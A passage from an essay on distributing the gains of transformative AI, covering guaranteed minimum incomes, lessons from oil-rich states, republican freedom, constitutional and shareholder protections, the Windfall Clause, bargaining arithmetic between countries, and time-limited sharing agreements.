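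This reasoning gives some support to a modest minimum. After enough growth, a fixed payment might cost 1 per cent of output, so the owners would gain very little by abolishing it. An attempt to equalise incomes would give them a much stronger motive to resist. But the owners might have other reasons to end even a cheap minimum, such as wanting to take the land its recipients live on or punish their critics.

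Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that stories of gradual disempowerment describe many ways for one loss of influence to cause another, but few ways for these losses to provoke resistance. People who expect to lose their jobs and influence may organise, strike or vote for new leaders well before AI can replace them. This makes a steady loss of power less likely, though resistance would have the best chance while employers and armies still needed people.

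Trammell and Patel think that people could keep some leverage even after their work lost its value, because the ability to cause destruction can also be a source of power. They mention that AI might let many more people make biological weapons, and they hope societies can find a less dangerous way to share power. They compare this to exercise, which used to be part of most people's work and now requires going to the gym.

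Kulveit replied that biological weapons threaten people more than they threaten machines, and that a government would have strong reasons to confine or shrink a population that could make them. That seems right, and a minimum that lasts only because its recipients could start a plague would not be secure for anyone.

### States that live on oil

Oil is the closest historical comparison, because a government with enough of it can pay its bills without taxing its people. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Some oil states may therefore be undemocratic for reasons that existed before anyone found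 the oil.

Autocrats with similar amounts of oil have treated their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. The president's small circle kept most of the money.

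Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers become generous when they fear a revolt. Oman's government, for example, had fought a long rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s. So a ruler who doesn't need people's work may still provide good hospitals. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect most threats early and return to repression whenever it felt safe.

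Norway is the best counterexample. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, but the country remains one of the most democratic in the world. Drago and Laine attribute this to the good government Norway had before it found oil. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, reliable courts and a critical press. They also cite Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already quite democratic did not.

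This is encouraging for countries that are already democracies when transformative AI arrives. But the Norwegian government gets only about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, so it still relies heavily on taxes from the rest of the economy. It also needs Norwegians to serve in the army, run the ministries and work on the oil platforms. Norway's experience suggests that good institutions can manage a windfall while the government still needs its people, but no country has yet tested whether those institutions would last without that need.

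### A payment that someone else can stop

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to this dependence even if nobody ever cuts the payments. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, whether or not they ever do. He calls this domination. *Just Freedom* (2014) gives the example of Nora, from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but nineteenth-century law gives him the power to forbid it. Pettit thinks Nora is not free, because everything she does depends on Torvald's goodwill.

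A universal minimum could leave people in Nora's position. Suppose the owner of an AI company pays everyone $100,000 a year and can stop paying anyone at any time. People might avoid criticising the owner, even if the owner had never punished a critic. Someone who received $20,000 a year that only a new law could take away would be poorer but could speak more freely. Raising the owner's payment to $200,000 would not help, because people would have more to lose.

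Something similar has happened in Kuwait, where oil money funds generous benefits for citizens. The emir suspended parliament in May 2024. A year later, AFP reported that more than 37,000 people had lost their citizenship since August 2024, many of them women who had become citizens by marriage. One woman found out when her bank card stopped working at a gym. The government promised that the women would keep their social benefits, but they lost their political rights. They might still count as included if judged by income alone, but on Pettit's view their share is not secure, because they have no say over whether the promise lasts.

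Critics reply that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. In "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017), Thomas Simpson pointed out that a large enough group could always join together and overpower anyone else. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, everyone is unfree in every society.

A weaker version of Pettit's idea survives this objection. A payment is more secure when more people must cooperate to stop it and when those people are more accountable to the recipients. An owner can cancel a gift alone, but cancelling a benefit guaranteed by law takes a majority of legislators, who may lose the next election. Until now, defying the law on a large scale has also required thousands of obedient officials and police officers, but AI could greatly reduce that number.

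### Constitutions, shares and votes

Putting a guaranteed income in the constitution greatly increases how many people have to agree to end it. Repealing an amendment to the American constitution takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states could block repeal. But the wording would need care. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the Permanent Fund but does not guarantee the dividend, which is why a governor could cut it in half.

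Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that national constitutions last about 19 years on average. Constitutions also need people to enforce them, and a president who controlled an automated army might ignore the guarantee without repealing it. But AI could strengthen such promises if engineers built the systems that run the treasury or the army to refuse orders that break the constitution. Everyone would then have to trust whoever built those systems and whoever could change them.

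Widely held shares have a similar weakness. They are harder to withdraw than a payment, but a government with obedient courts could still take them by changing the share register. Private owners can also take much of the shares' value without seizing them, as Russian managers did by issuing new shares to their allies.

Owning most of a company does not always mean controlling it, either. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 13 per cent of the shares in Meta, which owns Facebook, but about 61 per cent of the votes, because some shares carry ten votes each. If the public owned the other 87 per cent, it would receive most of the profits, but Zuckerberg could still outvote it. Shareholders have power only if their shares carry enough votes and they can act together.

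*How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that people don't need jobs to vote, so they will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Retired people are good evidence for this. The American government spends more than a third of its budget on Social Security and Medicare, mostly for people who have stopped working, and politicians rarely dare to cut either. But retirees also have the support of workers, who have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. Under full automation, retirees would have to keep their benefits without that support.

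Democracies also differ a great deal in how much they redistribute. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) compares the United States, the United Kingdom and Finland, which had almost the same inequality before taxes and benefits in 2019, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.51 on the OECD's measure. After taxes and benefits, it was 0.40 in the United States, 0.37 in the United Kingdom and 0.27 in Finland. Ova warns that differences in pensions and employment partly explain why the starting figures are so close. Ova's theory is that elites redistribute only as much as they must to prevent a revolution. But Finland does not seem closer to revolution than the United States, so the difference probably has more to do with what voters and parties have chosen.

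People could use their votes to defend a generous minimum, but they may not choose to. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy does not consistently reduce after-tax inequality. People who would gain from redistribution often vote for right-wing populists instead, and *What is Work For?* (2026) considers whether this is because they value work for more than its pay. Someone who has lost a job to AI may care more about a promise to bring it back than about a larger payment.

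### Equal shares or shared control

Critics who say that the division of the gains decides who has power could be concluding either that everyone needs a roughly equal share, or that nobody should have too much control over the government, the army or the most capable AI, however unequal incomes are.

Dividing income equally is not enough to protect a guaranteed minimum, and it may not be necessary. Suppose two countries both guarantee everyone $50,000 a year. In the first, a few families receive half of all income, but they cannot fund election campaigns or own newspapers, and an elected parliament controls the army's AI systems. In the second, incomes are almost equal, but one general can command every drone. The minimum is safer in the first country, even though incomes there are far less equal.

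The first country would have to work hard to keep money out of politics. Elon Musk spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 American elections, about 0.1 per cent of a fortune of more than $250 billion. If his fortune had been a tenth as large, the same spending would have taken only about 1 per cent of it. Dividing the gains somewhat more equally would therefore do little to limit the influence of the very rich. A country would need either much smaller fortunes or strict rules on how people can use them.

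Full automation would also make it harder to separate wealth from control. A rich person who wants to intimidate a city today has to hire people, who can refuse, resign or talk to journalists. Someone who owned a million capable robots would already have a workforce and possibly an army. The share each person owns matters a great deal for this kind of capital, because an owner with 60 per cent of a country's robots might be able to overpower everyone else.

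Spreading control requires some limits on allocation, mainly on what people control rather than on what they consume. Someone who spends a thousand times the average income on houses and travel threatens the minimum much less than someone who directs a tenth of the country's computing power. A government could let investors receive most of an AI company's profits while giving the public a veto over how the company uses its systems, although the veto would need protection from whoever was in office.

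Spreading control among the rich would not be enough to make the minimum last. In 1215, English barons made King John accept limits on his power in Magna Carta, but it did little for the unfree peasants who made up much of the population. A hundred rival owners of AI companies might limit one another's power and still agree to stop paying everyone else. The people who live on the minimum would need some control of their own, such as votes that bind whoever controls the AI.

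## Agreeing on inclusion before agreeing on shares

The barons of 1215 could leave the peasants out of Magna Carta because they did not need the peasants' agreement. People who expect to lose their bargaining power therefore have reason to settle what they can while others still need them. On this reasoning, giving inclusion priority means deciding it first. Someone who cares a great deal about how the gains are divided can still want to guarantee everyone a part before negotiating shares, because a quarrel over shares might lose the gains for everyone.

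### Forty for certain, or a chance of fifty

Suppose two countries each have 1 unit of income and would have 100 between them if they cooperated on transformative AI. One proposes to take 60 and leave the other 40. The second country could accept or hold out for 50, but if the talks fail, both stay at 1.

If well-being is logarithmic, 40 is worth 3.69, 50 is worth 3.91 and 1 is worth nothing. Let *p* be the chance that holding out wrecks the talks. Holding out pays only if

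(1 − *p*) × 3.91 > 3.69

so *p* must be below about 6 per cent. If well-being rises in a straight line with income, the condition is 50(1 − *p*) + *p* > 40, and holding out pays up to a risk of about 20 per cent.

| Well-being | Holding out for 50 pays if the risk of failure is below | Lowest offer worth accepting if refusal is as likely to bring failure as 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/*c* | 0.5% | 2 |
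| ln *c* | 6% | 7 |
| *c* | 20% | 25.5 |

The countries are arguing over 10 units but risk losing nearly everything they could gain. The faster the value of extra income falls as a country gets richer, the less those 10 units are worth compared with the loss if talks fail.

The same arithmetic helps whoever makes the first offer. If refusing means an even chance of 50 or failure, a country with logarithmic well-being should accept anything above 7, which leaves the other country 93. If its well-being is 1 − 1/*c* instead, it should accept 2. The curve that gives the strongest case for putting inclusion first is therefore also the one under which people should accept the smallest share.

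A greedy first offer is risky too. With logarithmic well-being, asking for 93 instead of 50 is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 14 percentage points to the risk of failure. People also refuse offers they find insulting. In the ultimatum game, a laboratory version of this problem, they often reject offers of less than about a fifth of the money, even though they then get nothing. This willingness to refuse protects the weaker side only while the stronger side needs its consent. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* uses the term "unilateral imposition" for cases where someone has enough power to shape the future without anyone else's agreement, and so has no need to bargain.

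### One large step or many small ones

The engineer Eric Drexler has made the best-known argument that enormous gains should make rivals cooperate. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked a London audience to imagine that humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. Fighting over them might then seem silly, because cooperation would be a safer way to become better off. A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. In a "Paretotopian" future, almost everyone is better off than today.

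Drexler's 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, compares taking half of all resources with taking 90 per cent. Suppose two sides start with half each, and each side's well-being rises with the logarithm of its resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent, a side that takes 90 per cent instead of half more than doubles its gain in well-being, which justifies a risk of failure of up to 59 per cent. The other side ends up with less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, taking 90 per cent adds only about 9 per cent to the gain and justifies a risk of no more than 8 per cent. Even the side left with a tenth would be 200 times as rich as before.

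Drexler noted that this depends on people facing the whole change as a single decision. If two countries each have 1 and AI doubles the total from 2 to 4, a country offered 1.6 should hold out for 2 unless the risk of failure exceeds 32 per cent. Thousandfold growth takes about ten doublings. If the countries negotiate each doubling separately, they will have ten occasions to hold out, and each time holding out will look like a much better bet than it would if they were negotiating over the whole gain at once.

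The argument also assumes that people only consume their income. If one country could use its 60 to conquer the other, the other's 40 would be worth very little. Drexler thinks countries with unequal resources can build defences that keep them safe from one another, but concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

### Leaving the decision to all of humanity

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) tried to postpone the question of shares. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. One aim was to avoid giving anyone alive a motive to fight over the AI's initial design.

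Yudkowsky imagined an objector called Dennis, who thinks fairness requires him to own the world. Yudkowsky would take advice from anyone, but would delete the adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. Advisers who can't ask for the world for themselves have no reason to recommend giving it to Dennis. They know who they are but can't use that knowledge, unlike people in Rawls's original position, who don't know who they are.

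In a second thought experiment, al-Qaeda terrorists are clever enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building one. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they would do better to tell him to distrust his present opinions and consult the wishes of the whole world. Yudkowsky thinks each side should follow the advice it would give the other.

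The essay also gives a reason not to divide the gains first. Yudkowsky rejected starting with an AI that grants each person's wishes separately, because no individual could later change the rules that separated them. Humanity could still decide together to split up later, but it might be unable to reverse a split already made. If that is right, dividing the gains too early is harder to correct than dividing them too late.

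Even a neutral starting point favours some people over others. As Yudkowsky admitted, the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". The programmers would have to choose whether to count infants and people with dementia, and how. If well-informed people still disagreed about shares, the AI would have no common wish to act on. Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete two days after writing it. His later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits the proposal to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

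Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made a less technical proposal, the "common good principle", which holds that people should build superintelligence only to benefit everyone, guided by ethical ideals that most people share. Bostrom wanted people to adopt this vague wording early, so that it had time to become an established norm, and make it specific later. For example, a company could promise to share any profits above $1 trillion a year equally among everyone. States could make a similar promise for anything they produced beyond 90 per cent of world output. They would give up almost nothing by signing, but a state that kept its promise could still hold 90 per cent of the world's income.

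### What the Windfall Clause would pay

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned the suggestion for companies into a possible contract. A company that signed would owe a rising proportion of its profits as they grew relative to world output:

| Annual profits as a share of world output | Proportion owed on profits within this range |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
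| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Their example is a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. It therefore owes $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits, or about $49 for each of ten billion people. The money could transform the lives of the poorest, but it would not give everyone a worthwhile share.

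The clause costs a company little as long as a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of owing the $488 billion every year from 2060. Discounting future payments by 10 per cent a year, they put the cost of the promise at $649 million. The drug company Gilead Sciences, the most generous corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million in that year alone. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that "the clock is ticking" because the promise becomes more expensive as a windfall becomes likelier and nearer. If the company instead had a 20 per cent chance of owing the same amount every year, starting in ten years, the same method would put the cost at $340 billion.

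Company law is another reason to agree early. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where directors may give only reasonable amounts to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge a promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him $5.3 billion, but they were reasonable pay at the time. By the same reasoning, a promise that is lawful while a windfall is very unlikely might be too generous once a windfall is likely.

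The clause settles how much companies give up but not who receives it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether every country should get the same amount, or every person, or whether poor countries should get more, and leave the answer to later negotiations. They wanted those talks to start while things were "calm", before some people were much richer and others resentful. Until the talks finish, a farmer in Malawi cannot know whether the clause includes her. A shorter paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), concedes that taxes might be better overall. It favours the clause partly because the clause needs the consent of a few companies instead of a majority of voters, and because it can pay people in other countries.

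### Insurance before anyone has won

People who do not know who will win have reason to insure one another. They cannot easily get this protection by investing. Bostrom and colleagues point out that many promising companies do not sell shares to the public, that a country committed to one industry cannot quickly switch to another, and that by the time a winning investment is obvious, most of its growth may be over.

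For example, suppose ten countries each have an income of 1. Each is equally likely to be the one that reaches 1,000, and the other nine will stay at 1. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, this lottery is worth only as much to each country as a guaranteed income of about 2. If they agreed in advance to share everything equally, each would be certain of about 101.

A country that pulls ahead should still prefer equal shares until its chance of winning passes about 67 per cent. But if the deal requires the winner to give up only 1 per cent, which would roughly double the income of each of the others, the leading country should accept it until its chance of winning is almost 99 per cent.

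This example counts against agreeing on inclusion first. The reason to insure fades as a winner emerges, but much sooner for a generous division than for a small minimum. If negotiators can settle only one while the outcome is uncertain, the example suggests that they should settle the shares, because the leader will still agree to a small minimum later. It also suggests that people who know nothing about their prospects would want far more than a minimum, although most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred a minimum to greater equality when equality would have lowered the average income.

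A minimum for every person is simpler to agree on than shares, and negotiators could sign it while they argued about the rest. They could spend years on the proportions, since equal shares for ten countries would give a country of five million people as much as one of a billion. If they settled the proportions first, a country might meanwhile go from one contender among several to certain winner in a few weeks, and then even the minimum would come too late.

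Leaders may also have a reason to share that does not depend on ignorance. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which companies can go faster by taking less care. Each company chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also the chance of avoiding a disaster if that company wins. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Companies choose less safety when "enmity", *e*, is higher, meaning that a rival's victory would be worse for them compared with a disaster. A company whose capability is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

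Sharing the prize makes losing less painful. If the winner donates a fraction τ, the enmity that matters for the race falls to

*e*(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ*d*)

where *d* measures how bad companies think the donations are compared with a disaster. Suppose *e* is 0.8, *d* is 0.2 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Without a clause, the chance of avoiding disaster is 25 per cent. If all the companies promise to donate half the prize, it rises to 45 per cent. The leader likes most of the causes that receive the money, so donating half costs it only a tenth of the prize's value. Taking the risk of disaster into account, its expected benefit rises from 0.25 to about 0.41 of the full prize.

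Bova and colleagues found that companies rarely want to withdraw from a clause once they know one another's capabilities. In this example, the leader would refuse only if its lead were more than 0.72, which is large enough for it to be careful without help. The result assumes that every company signs and keeps its promise, and that a disaster would hurt them all equally.

The size of the donation matters a great deal in the model. If the winner gave up only 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding disaster would rise from 25 to 25.2 per cent. A very small minimum may be easy to agree on, but it leaves competitors with almost as much reason to race. Making the race safer requires agreeing early on how to divide a substantial part of the gains.

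### While the shares remain open

People can still take shares while an agreement on them is postponed. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. Within 15 months, Spain and Portugal had signed a treaty dividing the lands beyond Europe between them, without including the people who lived there in the negotiations. The two countries had no maps of the Americas, and Columbus thought he had reached Asia. Brazilians still speak Portuguese because of where the treaty drew the line.

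The same thing could happen faster and on a larger scale in space. Forethought warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead might claim unowned resources in the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever captured a good part of it could outgrow every rival without fighting a war, leaving little for later talks on fair shares to decide.

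Early gains also improve a country's position in the final talks. In the example with two countries, suppose the one offered 40 had already secured 10 that it would keep if the talks failed. With logarithmic well-being, it would then accept up to a 14 per cent risk of the talks failing to hold out for 50, compared with 6 per cent without the early gain. If both countries expect a final division, each has reason to grab what it can beforehand and then bargain harder. *AI 2040* raises the same concern about dividing space according to bargaining power.

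Promises may not hold either, as Huang and Manning argued about the Windfall Clause in their essay for the Collective Intelligence Project. They also doubted that governments would let a company become rich enough to trigger the clause. The Bell System, America's telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4 per cent of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and the government later broke it up. The clause's 20 per cent rate starts only when a company's profits, not just its revenue, reach 1 per cent of world output. The clause may never pay out much if governments break up companies well before that point, and if governments are unable to do so, it is hard to see who would enforce it.

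A company can break a vague promise more easily because nobody can prove that it has. If it owes $488 billion and pays $100 billion, it has defaulted, but if it promised only "broad benefit", it could pay the same $100 billion and say it had kept its word.

### Shares that expire

Countries could avoid both a permanent division and a free-for-all by agreeing on shares for a limited time. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. If AI made events move much faster, the limit could instead depend on how much computation had taken place. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

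Forethought's main example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries founded it in 1964 under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones in 1969 and brought those into force in 1973. The promise of a second negotiation helped persuade other countries to join a project that the United States dominated. The American company Comsat started with about 61 per cent of the system, but the permanent agreement limited any member to 40 per cent of the votes, so the United States gave up its majority. But the United States still needed other countries to carry calls at the far end, whereas a country with superintelligent AI might not need anyone.

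The rule for what happens if the second negotiation fails is therefore crucial. Suppose an interim agreement gives one country 60% of the gains and another 40%, and continues until both accept a new one. The country with 60% can keep its advantage forever by refusing every proposal. If the agreement instead lapses into equal shares, that country has to offer something the other prefers to an equal split. Lapsing into equal shares also weakens the motive to grab gains early, provided the interim rules limit what each country can take and make it give up anything it takes beyond the limit.

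Some limits would be easiest to agree on now, while few governments expect to need them. Forethought suggests that new space laws make any claim to resources beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and thinks this might meet little resistance. Other rules could take effect only when, for example, the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. *AI 2040* similarly suggests handing out space a tenth at a time. A temporary agreement could also cover things people already use, such as computing power or the returns of a public wealth fund.

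The universal minimum should not expire when the shares do. By the second negotiation, people without jobs might have nothing left to bargain with, and a country that wanted better terms could threaten to let their income lapse. An agreement could prevent this by making the minimum permanent and allowing later negotiators to raise it but not lower it. Everything above the minimum would still come up for renewal.
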